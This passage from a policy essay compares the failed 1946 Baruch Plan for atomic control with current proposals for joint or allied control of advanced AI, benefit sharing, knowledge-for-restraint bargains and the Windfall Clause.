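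But the danger to America was smaller than this suggests. Gromyko's plan mainly covered weapons and left the raw materials and science behind them largely uncontrolled. The United States would probably have kept its plants and certainly its experienced engineers, so it could have rebuilt an arsenal sooner than anyone else could build a first one. It would have been most vulnerable if a crisis in Europe had come before the new bombs were ready.

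Although the American plan's transition was one-sided, it would have led to a better outcome than Gromyko's ban. Once the authority was in full operation, a country that cheated could hope for only a head start. Suppose that each major power needs 12 months to turn a seized plant into a bomb, but one has prepared secretly and needs only six. If the others seize their plants on the same day, the cheat has the only bombs for six months. That is a serious danger, though Baruch presumed that nobody would start a war with just one bomb. Under Gromyko's ban, a successful cheat might have a monopoly for years, since the others would have no warning and perhaps no plants to seize.

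### What both governments did during the talks

Neither side slowed its bomb programme while its diplomats talked. On 1 July 1946, 17 days after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and on 25 July it exploded another there under water. The tests broke no promise, because Baruch had offered to stop making bombs only after the controls were working, but they were a strange accompaniment to an offer of disarmament. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the world's stock of atomic bombs, which was nearly all American for most of this time, rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

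The United States was also buying up uranium and thorium. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, claimed in December 1945 that a trust run by America and its allies controlled 97% of the world's uranium output and 65% of its thorium supply. He hoped to delay or stop the Soviet programme by depriving it of fuel. The United States was therefore trying to keep uranium from the Soviet Union shortly before proposing common ownership of it, a plan that needed Soviet agreement.

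The Soviets had sped up their own bomb project after Hiroshima, with help from spies in the American programme. According to an account published by the Wilson Center, Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, drew up requests for technical information and assessed what came back from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, and other agents. News of Soviet atomic espionage broke in February 1946, a month before the consultants finished their report, and reduced American support for sharing anything. The espionage also made American secrets less valuable in negotiations than most Americans assumed.

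On 31 December, ten members of the Atomic Energy Commission voted for the report based on Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, but a news report from the time, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, describes it as the commission's decision. The abstentions amounted to a veto, since no scheme could work without the Soviet Union. The Soviets objected that the plan didn't prohibit the bomb.

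Under the terms the majority approved, a grave violation might give other states the right of self-defence that the Charter already recognized. That clause makes Baruch's fight over the veto look rather pointless. A Security Council vote could neither stop a government from defending itself nor force a great power to accept punishment without a war. Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that the veto was probably strategically worthless.

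Debate dragged on into 1948. When the United States proposed suspending the commission's work, the Ukrainian delegate, Dmitry Manuilsky, complained in a speech recorded by the United Nations that this would wreck the resolutions on removing atomic weapons from national arsenals. The arsenals were already growing by then, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

### Why the plans failed

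Some historians doubt that the offer was ever genuine. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest several likely motives for Baruch's changes, including his wish to be more than a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and to limit the risk to the United States. They also cite the historian Shane Maddock, who takes the harsher view that Baruch designed the plan as an obvious piece of propaganda. Their own account of the talks comes close to Maddock's view, since they hold that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

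Not everyone involved was necessarily insincere. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the consultants believed their plan could work. Truman was interested enough to put a proposal before the United Nations, but lost interest as he came to see Soviet foreign policy as aggressive. Baruch and his team seem to have thought they had offered as much as was safe, and preferred no agreement to a more generous one. A rival would have found it hard to tell which of these people spoke for the United States. Maddock's view also leaves open whether Stalin could have bound the United States to its offer by accepting it in public. Even an offer made for show can bind its maker that way, but Stalin never tried, so nobody can know.

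Another explanation is that Stalin would have rejected any terms. Soviet files in the Digital Archive's collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe that Moscow proposed Gromyko's plan for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme, without expecting the Americans to accept it.

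This evidence suggests that the Soviets were very unlikely to accept Baruch's terms. It is weaker evidence that no terms could have worked, because Soviet leaders were reacting to an offer that left them exposed for years. They could also decline, tolerate the American monopoly for a few more years, and end it by building their own bomb. Any offer would have had to look better to Stalin than that, and a promise of eventual equality added little when his own scientists were already working toward it.

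The design had faults of its own that better drafting could have eased, chiefly the long transition and the lack of a fixed date for American disarmament. A set timetable, or a partial halt to American production at the start, would have given the Soviets something early. But it would also have weakened the United States' protection in Europe, and American politicians who had just read about Soviet spies were unwilling to accept that.

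Secrecy also did damage that was harder to see, because it protected a bad estimate from challenge. Groves usually estimated that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. His confidence rested partly on his efforts to corner the uranium supply, but these were a state secret, so he could win arguments by telling opponents that they didn't know the facts. He persuaded Truman that the monopoly would last a long time. But the Soviets tested a bomb four years after the first American test, about as soon as Bush and Conant had expected.

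The error mattered because a president who expected to keep the monopoly until the 1960s would see little risk in failed talks and could hold out for everything he wanted. If he had expected to lose it in three years, he would have had good reason to trade it quickly, even on imperfect terms.

Bureaucratic politics also shaped the offer. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy inside the State Department. Sceptical members of Congress had undermined his earlier attempts because he left them out. Zaidi and Dafoe list this kind of muddling through among the main lessons of the case.

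They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. This is plausible given the deep mistrust between the two powers, but the causes weren't independent. Secrecy produced the false estimate of how long the monopoly would last, the false estimate made Americans comfortable with having no deal, and their comfort made the offer less generous and less sincere. Correcting one mistake early might have weakened several causes at once. It might not have been enough to secure a deal, since Stalin would still have had spies, scientists and plenty of reasons to distrust the Americans.

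### An advantage that was running out

The United States was in an unusual position for a leader, and was offering to trade its advantage while it still had value. The consultants expected the situation to change profoundly within five to 20 years whatever the country did, so international control would only speed up the loss of a monopoly that would end anyway. They also feared that America would be at a disadvantage in a world where everyone had the bomb, because it was reluctant to strike first.

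An AI leader that expects its lead to grow has less reason to offer joint control, and its rival has more to fear from waiting than Stalin had. The comparison suggests that such offers are easiest to make when the leader expects its rival to catch up. If so, honest estimates of how long a lead will last are very valuable, and a government should be wary of getting them from people whose importance depends on the lead, such as Groves, who held the atomic secrets and had a policy to defend.

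Zaidi and Dafoe also draw lessons about support at home. They find that a frightening new technology can make very radical proposals respectable, especially after a disaster such as a world war. Much of the support is shallow, because idealists, hard-headed defenders of national power and officials protecting their departments may all back the same plan for different reasons. A proposal can't become policy without the defenders of national power, but they are often the first to withdraw their support. Technical experts can lend a plan authority and still lose to opponents who call them naive. An offer can also harm the leader even if it fails, as the early disclosures of information might have done.

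They warn that the episode is only a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore give more weight to how people formed their beliefs and made decisions than to the failure of the talks. The thinner historical record on the Soviet side is another reason for caution. Nobody can work out from 1946 how often such offers fail, or whether Stalin would have accepted a shorter transition under a president who believed Bush and Conant.

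The analogy with AI is also weak in ways that matter for joint control. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments owned the atomic programmes, and inspectors can track uranium with less disruption to ordinary industry than they could monitor AI. The largest difference may be the value of an equal share. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. Giving each side its own plants could therefore have made both fairly safe, even if one had more bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful, so a rival that received an equal share of today's systems might still worry about who would have the better ones next year.

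## Designing joint control of advanced AI

No government has yet made an offer for AI like the one the United States made in 1946, but several writers have drafted possible terms. Such terms have to specify who joins the project, how members vote, who holds the chips and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), who may use the results, and what happens to each country's own AI projects.

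The proposals differ most in the role they give the rival. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, would merge a top American company with a top Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and give both countries whatever the merged lab produced. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would have the United States develop advanced AI with its allies and the large Western technology companies. He thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has important military uses and the risk of espionage is very high. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would have the United States and eight other countries found the project and let China join later with fewer rights.

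People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, but they mean different things by it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close, according to remarks quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* is a plan to make Europe more competitive by pooling investment that no single European government or company could afford. Belfield doubts the comparison because CERN could include adversaries only while its physics had little military use. He prefers the American F-35 fighter programme, which ranked allies in tiers by how much they paid.

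Guerreschi (2025), in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, calls for a new Baruch Plan, with a global body designed by an assembly like the American constitutional convention of 1787 and extra weight for powerful states. He argues that other countries would not obey strict bans that Washington and Beijing had written without them. This is a real problem for a lab run by two countries, but his proposal mostly covers how to negotiate a treaty and leaves the design of the project to the negotiators.

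### How the United States gave up control of Intelsat

Forethought bases its draft on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members contributed capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information.

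The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the terms guaranteed it at least 50.5%. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system. But 14 kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it on their own.

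Permanent agreements replaced these terms in 1973. They capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the system, and ended COMSAT's management of the system by 1979. The United States held a majority for about nine years, then lost it under a procedure it had accepted at the start.

The 1964 agreement required the United States to hold new negotiations but didn't set the new voting shares. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and the American negotiators tried to make the interim terms last as long as possible. The other members' best assurance was probably their own growing strength. But an AI leader whose advantage was increasing would enter the second round of talks stronger than it entered the first. Forethought's AI draft lets the permanent terms wait until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might no longer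 need its partners.

Intelsat is also poor evidence about reassuring a rival. The Soviet Union stayed out and started a small competing system in 1971. Members' armed forces had their own satellites, so sharing Intelsat didn't mean sharing control of something that could be used to conquer anyone. Intelsat does show that a leader may accept limits on its control for the sake of speed and goodwill, and that allies may accept a junior position if they expect it to improve.

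### Votes and vetoes

In Forethought's draft, the United States gets 52% of the equity and the eight other founders share 15%. The eight are Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with the United States, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. The draft leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Another 10% is reserved for all countries in good standing, meaning those that have stopped training frontier models without permission and have not attacked members. Other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23%, but companies get no votes.

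The United States would therefore win every ordinary vote by itself. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, need two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders together hold 67%, just enough. If China bought the whole 23%, and every country with part of the reserved 10% voted with it, they would have 33%, just short of a veto.

The allies aren't necessarily much safer. If companies buy the whole 23% and non-voting shares aren't counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could also make the major decisions alone. In Forethought's summary, a further rule prevents this by requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, so any four of the nine could block a major decision. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this rule, so the allies might be unable to restrain the United States.

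China faces a further difficulty because the members decide who is in good standing. If China stayed outside the project, the founders could vote to cut off its benefits even if it had kept its commitments.

### Chips, weights and national projects

Forethought proposes putting half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founding country a part, so that two-thirds of them would have to cooperate to unlock a model. The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought wants these measures because the United States might try to take over the data centres after the project had built AGI.

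The measures would be hard to make reliable. Encryption protects a stored model better than a running one, because the chips have to work with the decrypted weights. A host with soldiers in the building might find a way to copy those weights or disconnect the kill switch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that international proposals depend on mechanisms, including enforcement through hardware, that aren't yet good enough for governments to rely on. Even a working kill switch would be a problem if each founder could use it alone, because New Zealand could then shut down a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

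Belfield describes a more limited form of shared control, in which the chips would begin a large training run only after all parties had approved it cryptographically. This gives every party a veto over the next model but does not cover existing ones.

Goldstein and Salib are more generous to the rival. Their proposed lab would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models about equally, because a model is of little use to a country whose rival can run 10,000 times as many copies. They don't say where the training chips would be or how the two governments would settle disagreements.

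Forethought's proposal limits national projects by having members agree not to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations unless the joint project approves. That is 50 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Even with approval, members would have to accept oversight to verify that the model could not do much to automate AI research. Goldstein and Salib rely instead on the joint lab being the best in the world. They designed it to address the problem that a government that promised to share its models could hand over an inferior one and keep a better one secret. The lab only partly solves this, because each government could have a secret team improve the joint model it receives, and that team would need only a small advance to get ahead.

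| Proposal | What the leader gives up | What the rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib: joint lab | Its lead, and about half of the computing power for running models | The same base model at the same time, and enough chips to use it |
| Forethought: founders first, others later | Sole control of major decisions, half of the data centres, and its own large training runs | Outside: restricted access, a share of profits and a promise to respect its sovereignty. Inside: also chips and votes, but no veto |
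| Belfield: allied partnership | Some control, to its allies | Nothing from the project at first; possible agreements in its last phase |

Only the joint lab comes close to the "strategic balance" of 1946, because China would have the model and the chips in its own territory. Under Forethought's draft, all the data centres would be in founding countries, so China would have no site to fall back on if the founders broke their promises.

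### AI compared with uranium

The 1946 plan relied on uranium being scarce and hard to do without. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control. Each of the nuclear goods under international export rules has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI lacks such choke points and cite DeepSeek's progress despite American export controls.

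Both have a point, because making the chips is much more concentrated than using them. A government can find the few factories that make advanced chips more easily than it can find every uranium mine, but the chips then go into ordinary businesses around the world. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a given model needs. If the computing needed for a model halved every year, then after three years a developer could build it with an eighth of the original amount and stay under a limit designed to prevent it. Forethought would let the project adjust its limit, and Belfield accepts that large algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for his institutions.

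Because AI models can be copied, joint control is easier in some ways and harder in others. Goldstein and Salib point out that one country's use of a model doesn't stop another from using it, so the leader can share it almost for free. The leader also can't take back a copy it has shared, though this commitment doesn't extend to later models. But thieves can copy a model's weights just as cheaply, whereas someone who steals uranium gets only the amount they took.

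Civilian and military uses overlapped in atomic energy too, but the industry was small and separate enough from the rest of the economy that a single authority could conceivably have owned all the dangerous work. Vaynman and Volpe observe that inspectors in a nuclear power station learn little about a country's conventional forces. Inspectors who examined an AI model closely enough to rule out military use might learn about its algorithms and training data, which could reveal weaknesses in the country's armed forces and companies.

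Companies also own the systems, so a joint project needs to buy or compel their cooperation. Under Forethought's design, the project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI and let companies invest. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a design on Guerreschi's website, offers participating labs long-term contracts and a share of revenue, and gives private funders non-voting shares to limit their influence. Goldstein and Salib don't explain what the owners of the merged companies would receive. This is a large gap, since OpenAI's investors would presumably expect a high price for half of their company's future.

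### A cartel instead of a treaty

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and are found throughout the economy. A state can easily hide military work, and an inspection that would catch it would reveal too many other secrets. They consider the idea of an inspection agency for AI models, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), fundamentally flawed. But *A CERN for AI is a distraction* calls for such an agency ahead of a joint lab, and Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify limits on frontier development.

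Vaynman and Volpe want to keep military uses of AI distinguishable from civilian ones, rather than control AI itself. In their Cold War example, long-range missiles and space rockets looked much the same in the early 1960s. By the 1970s the superpowers had put their missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel to carry heavier loads. Those choices had other purposes, but they also made the two easy to tell apart.

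One proposal is for a cartel of leading states and companies that would deliberately make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Military systems might have to carry digital watermarks, use separate hardware and networks, and make decisions that people can follow and audit. Members would supply military AI and security guarantees only to countries that accepted the same standards. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, as they did with the Chemical Weapons Convention, where American chemical firms faced losses of up to $600 million a year if they were shut out of the markets it regulated.

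The leader would give up much less in the cartel than in a joint project. It would keep its models, chips and lead, but accept marks and audits on its military systems. A rival in the cartel would see those systems more clearly and have a say in the standards, but would get no share of the technology.

The audits are the weak part. A government that wanted to cheat would leave off the watermark, and the others could discover this only by inspecting systems that Vaynman and Volpe expect states to hide. Separate hardware might be easier to observe from outside. Vaynman and Volpe also admit that the cartel can work only if cheating brings a small and short-lived advantage and nobody gains a massive benefit from reaching AGI first. A cartel would therefore help calm an ordinary arms race, but would probably break down over the decisive advantage that rivals fear most.

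### How a joint project could fail

A host government might seize the project's data centres. Baruch allowed for up to a year between the seizure of an atomic plant and a bomb, but a government that seized a data centre with a finished model could start using it the same day. The other members would have to watch for earlier signs, such as the host replacing foreign staff, refusing to test the kill switch or connecting its own networks to the site. Spreading the computing power among the members would help, but it is expensive. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* recommends no more than five sites for about 200,000 advanced Nvidia chips. With five sites, at least four of Forethought's nine founders would have no site.

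A secret national project would be harder to detect than an outside company's progress. If a company released a better model, everyone would know that the joint lab had fallen behind, but a government with a secret model would have no reason to release it. Members might still notice that well-known researchers had declined to join the joint lab and stopped publishing, or that a country's armed forces showed no interest in the joint models.

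Deadlock is most likely in an equal partnership. Intelsat's smaller members could supply the missing votes when the United States and Europe disagreed, but a lab with two equal owners has nobody to break a tie. Its founding agreement would need a rule for disagreements. For example, both countries could keep using the existing models but start no large training run until they agree. This rule would still favour whichever side was more willing to wait. Repeated delays over routine budgets would be an early warning, especially if the governments also began putting new money into their own labs.

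A project that its host dominates could still appear to work well. Most of Intelsat's early decisions were unanimous, which may mean that the members agreed or that they saw little point in opposing a country with 60% of the votes. A better test is whether the leader ever drops a proposal it cares about because others object. Members could also look at the nationalities of the managers and of the companies that win contracts. They could learn this in the first year or two, while they still had some bargaining power.

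### Projects that leave the rival out

Belfield compares allied, private and purely American projects, and ranks the allied one as the most peaceful and least adversarial. Mueller similarly suggests, in a footnote to his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a project without China might reassure Beijing if allies seemed likely to moderate America's behaviour. This is plausible, since allies with real votes could make it harder for an aggressive American government to use AI against China.

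But an allied project would also pool money, talent and chips, which could increase the lead that China fears. Forethought wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, to put the project decisively ahead and give it room to slow down at dangerous moments. Beijing might not believe that it would slow down. In the earlier illustration, the rival put the overall risk of waiting at 15%. Suppose an allied project doubled the chance that the leader would gain a decisive advantage, from 30% to 60%, but cut the chance that it would abuse that advantage from 50% to 30%. The overall risk would rise to 18%, even though the leader had become more trustworthy.

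Forethought tries to offset this by having the founders offer outsiders benefits and promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Outsiders that refuse the terms would be shut out of AI-related trade. China could easily see this as an ultimatum, particularly if it had to stop its own frontier training before it knew whether the founders would keep their word.

Opening the project to China as an equal would avoid this problem, but neither government seems close to doing so. After the US–China summit of September 2026, the two countries planned a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation, and President Trump had made clear he did not want to share the American lead. His adviser David Sacks said the United States could neither trust nor verify Chinese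 commitments on AI, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

China may not want a joint project either. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom VOA also quotes, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. A government that believes this has little reason to accept a minority share in its rival's project.

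## Offering money, access and knowledge

A leader that refuses to share control of its AI projects can still share their benefits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this: sharing the resources that go into AI, access to finished systems, and the money. The resources include chips and knowledge, which the table separates because a leader can stop renting out chips but cannot take back a training method it has shared.

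| What the leader shares | What it is worth to the rival | Does it narrow the gap in power? | Can the leader withdraw it? | How the rival could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | It buys anything that is for sale | Slightly, unless the sums are enormous | It can stop future payments but not recover past ones | Paying for its own AI weapons |
| Use of models | Better services and research without the cost of development | Somewhat, though the leader can keep its best models | Yes, at once, if the models run on the leader's computers | Hacking, surveillance, weapons research |
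| Chips and computing power | The means to train and run its own models | A lot, if the rival owns the chips | Rented computing, yes; delivered chips, no | Secret training of dangerous models |
| Technical knowledge | Years of research and mistakes saved | Yes, and permanently | No | Military use, or passing it on to others |

Dennis and colleagues mostly have poorer countries in mind, rather than a rival close to the frontier. They point out, for example, that chips do little for a country without the engineers to use them. China has the engineers, so extra chips would help it more than almost any other country, and giving it chips would worry the leader more. Money would be less useful to China. Recipients usually like cash because they can spend it on whatever they need, but China is already rich, and the United States will not let it buy the advanced chips it lacks.

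Access to models is the easiest of the four to adjust. A developer can keep a model on its own computers and let outsiders send it requests through an API. It can then offer an older model, filter the answers, limit the speed or monitor what customers do. Each restriction makes the offer safer for the leader but less useful to the rival. A foreign government would also have to send its questions to the leader's computers, so it probably wouldn't use the model for its most important work. Releasing the model's weights would let the government run the model on its own computers, but anyone could download the weights and the leader could never recall them.

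### Dependence or strength

The earlier illustration can show why it matters whether the leader can withdraw a benefit. A rival that would lose 2 from war and 10 from subjugation would wait if it put the risk of subjugation at 20% or less. Benefits worth 1, which it would lose if it attacked or if the leader broke its promise, would raise that threshold to about 27%.

But if the rival comes to rely on the leader's models and closes its own laboratories, being cut off would lower its payoff by a further 3. Waiting is then worth (1 − p) × 1 − p × 13, where p is the risk that the leader breaks its promise. The threshold is now only about 21%, so dependence has cancelled most of what the benefits achieved. Dennis and colleagues see the same danger for poorer countries, which could end up more vulnerable than before if they planned around benefits that then stopped.

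Now suppose that the leader gives the same benefit, worth 1, in a form that the rival keeps whether it waits or attacks, such as downloaded weights. The gift then doesn't affect the rival's choice, so the threshold is 20% again. If the gift also improves the rival's cyberweapons and cuts its loss from war to 1.5, the threshold falls to 15%, making an attack more likely.

A permanent gift can still help by making the rival harder to subjugate. If it lowers the risk of subjugation from 25% to 10%, the rival will wait even with a threshold of 15%. Fearon advises a rising state to give away some of its strength for this reason. A leader that follows this advice should look for technology that is more useful for defence than for attack. Dennis and colleagues suggest AI for cyber defence and for detecting disease outbreaks. They note that the United States already shares satellite-tracking data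 with China, because a collision in orbit would harm both.

### Trading restraint for knowledge

A leader could also share knowledge one piece at a time, since it can withhold the next piece even though it cannot take back earlier ones. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a bargain mathematically. In the model, the lagging state gives up its pursuit of the most powerful AI in exchange for a steady supply of less advanced technology.

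The model has two players, a leader and a laggard, and no fixed end. Each has a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in units, and the leader starts some number of units ahead. At a level that neither knows beforehand, one of them will discover "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation and ends the contest. Each period has four steps:

1. Each player decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
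2. A player that does research makes a discovery with probability ν. It may also cause an accident, with probability ϕ, that costs both players λ.
3. If the discovery goes beyond what anyone knew before, there is a probability θ that it is transformative AI.
4. If the contest continues, the player with more knowledge decides how much to share. Shared knowledge carries no risk of accidents, because its owner has already tested it.

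Each unit of knowledge yields α per period. The players split α equally if both have the unit, and if only one has it, that player keeps all of α. The first to reach transformative AI receives τ in every later period, while the other player loses κ. Both players multiply next period's payoffs by a discount factor, δ.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader shares nothing when it reaches transformative AI. If the leader ever withholds a discovery it owes, or the laggard does research, they stop cooperating for good, which usually means a race.

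The pact is self-enforcing because the gap between the leader and the laggard never grows. The laggard could rejoin the race at any time with as good a chance as it has today, so the leader always has the same reason to keep sharing.

Regular payments of money don't have this property. While the laggard takes the money and stays idle, the leader pulls further ahead, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would return to the race before that point. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying even earlier, so the deal may collapse before it begins. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take it and keep racing. Stafford and Trager do find cases where regular payments work and sharing knowledge does not. Payments are least effective when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

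### A gap of the right size

If basic AI knowledge isn't very valuable, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, sometimes without being paid. If it is somewhat more valuable and the stakes of winning are high, the pact works only when the gap is moderate, because a laggard that is very close would rather try to win and a leader that is very far ahead would rather keep its discoveries. If basic knowledge is more valuable still, the pact doesn't work at any gap.

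In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical cases, ν is 0.4, θ is 0.1, α is 0.9, τ is 1, κ is 4 and δ is 0.95. Each player doing research adds λ × ϕ, or 0.25, to every player's expected loss from accidents. They find that the pact holds only if the gap is exactly two units, and working out what each side can expect shows why.

In each period of the pact, there is a 36% chance (0.4 × 0.9) that the leader makes an ordinary discovery and hands over a unit, which brings the laggard 0.45 per period from the next period on. If a period is a year and the discount factor is 0.95, that stream is worth 19 times its yearly amount, or 8.55, so the expected gain is about 3.08. Accidents reduce the laggard's payoff by 0.25. The leader also has a 4% chance of reaching transformative AI, which would mean a loss of 19 × 4 = 76 for the laggard, or 3.04 on average. The total is about −0.21 per period. The contest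 has a 96% chance of lasting into the next period, so the pact as a whole is worth −0.21 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.96), or about −2.4, to the laggard.

In a race, the laggard would pay for its own research and suffer twice as many accidents, but it might overtake the leader. The leader must choose just after a discovery, when it can hand over a unit or keep it and start a race. The values below come from the same arithmetic and leave out income from knowledge the players already have.

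| Gap | Laggard: keep the pact | Laggard: race | Leader: share | Leader: withhold and race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | −2.4 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 24.9 | The laggard races |
| 2 units | −2.4 | −4.7 | 28.2 | 27.3 | The pact holds |
| 3 units | −2.4 | −8.2 | 28.2 | 28.7 | The leader stops sharing |

The laggard expects to lose from the pact because it is agreeing to let the other side win, and it accepts only because racing would be worse. But the laggard cannot attack in the model, and Stafford and Trager leave conflict and sabotage to later work. If it could stop the leader with a strike worth −2 to it on the same scale, it would prefer the strike to a pact worth −2.4, so sharing knowledge may prevent a race and still leave a risk of war.

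An assurance would help. Suppose the leader could convincingly promise to treat the laggard well, so that the laggard would lose 1 per period instead of 4 if it came second, while the leader still expected to lose 4 if it came second. The pact would then be worth about 23.5 to the laggard, which would keep to it even at a gap of one unit, where racing would be worth 21.0. But the promise has to hold after the leader has transformative AI, so it is subject to the commitment problem. If coming second became less harmful for both players, the pact would fail at every gap, because the leader would no longer fear the race enough to share anything.

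Stafford and Trager also tested what happens when one side can cheat in secret. In one version, the laggard can do hidden research. In another, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader owes it one unit every few periods. The pact survives in some cases in both versions, but in fewer than when both sides can see everything. When discoveries are hidden, the pact can also collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has discovered nothing for a while may have nothing new to hand over, and the laggard can't tell this from a breach.

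Deciding what counts as a unit is the harder practical problem. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a set date. That would at least be simple to write into a treaty, but nobody can say whether an American lead of seven or eight months is a gap of one, two or three units. If Chinese leaders believe they can catch up, they will behave like the laggard in the first row of the table.

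### A pledge to give away extreme profits

Payments might be more reliable if the leader's companies committed to them before earning the money. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies legally commit to donating part of any profits too large to earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. The amount depends on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its band.

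| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this band to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profits.

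That is a very large donation but a modest offer to a rival. Divided equally among the world's roughly eight billion people, it would come to about $61 each a year, or about $85 billion for China's 1.4 billion. The Chinese government would welcome the money but would hardly accept it as compensation for living under another country's decisive strategic advantage.

The proposal's main attraction is its low expected cost. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that for a company with a 1% chance of earning such profits by 2060, the pledge would have an expected cost of about $650 million in present value. They compare this with the roughly $414 million, in 2010 dollars, that the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The comparison makes the pledge look more expensive than it is, because the $650 million covers the whole commitment and the donor gave its money in a single year. The low expected cost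 should also make the pledge lawful under American company law, since courts judge a decision by what managers could expect when they made it.

A pledge could also make a race less dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race in which all the companies give up part of their winnings, so they compete for a smaller prize. The pledge has this effect only if the companies expect to have to pay.

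### Who would collect

A company that signs the clause at a cost of $650 million would later owe $488 billion a year, and by then it could afford very good lawyers to help it avoid paying. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about contractual loopholes and creative accounting, which they think careful drafting could partly prevent. They admit that the clause probably couldn't stop a company that deliberately broke its word.

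OpenAI offers an early warning that commitments to share future profits may not last. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues reported in early 2025 that OpenAI was planning to move away from this arrangement to attract investors, even though it had not yet earned the profits the cap was meant for.

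American courts could hold an American company to its pledge, but a foreign rival would depend on the American government to allow this. Washington could change the law, take over the company or tax the profits before they were shared. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the clause could release companies from their obligations if taxes and donations together became too heavy. This is sensible if the purpose is to help the public, since a tax can do that too, but a rival would notice that a new American tax could cancel its share.

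A promise by the government itself would be harder to enforce, because no court has authority over it. The record on foreign aid isn't encouraging. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 countries exceeded that target in 2023. They also describe a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. This is better than relying on donations, because the fund would have a claim on the profits before they arrived, but the companies' home government could still freeze the payments.

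### Recruiting other countries

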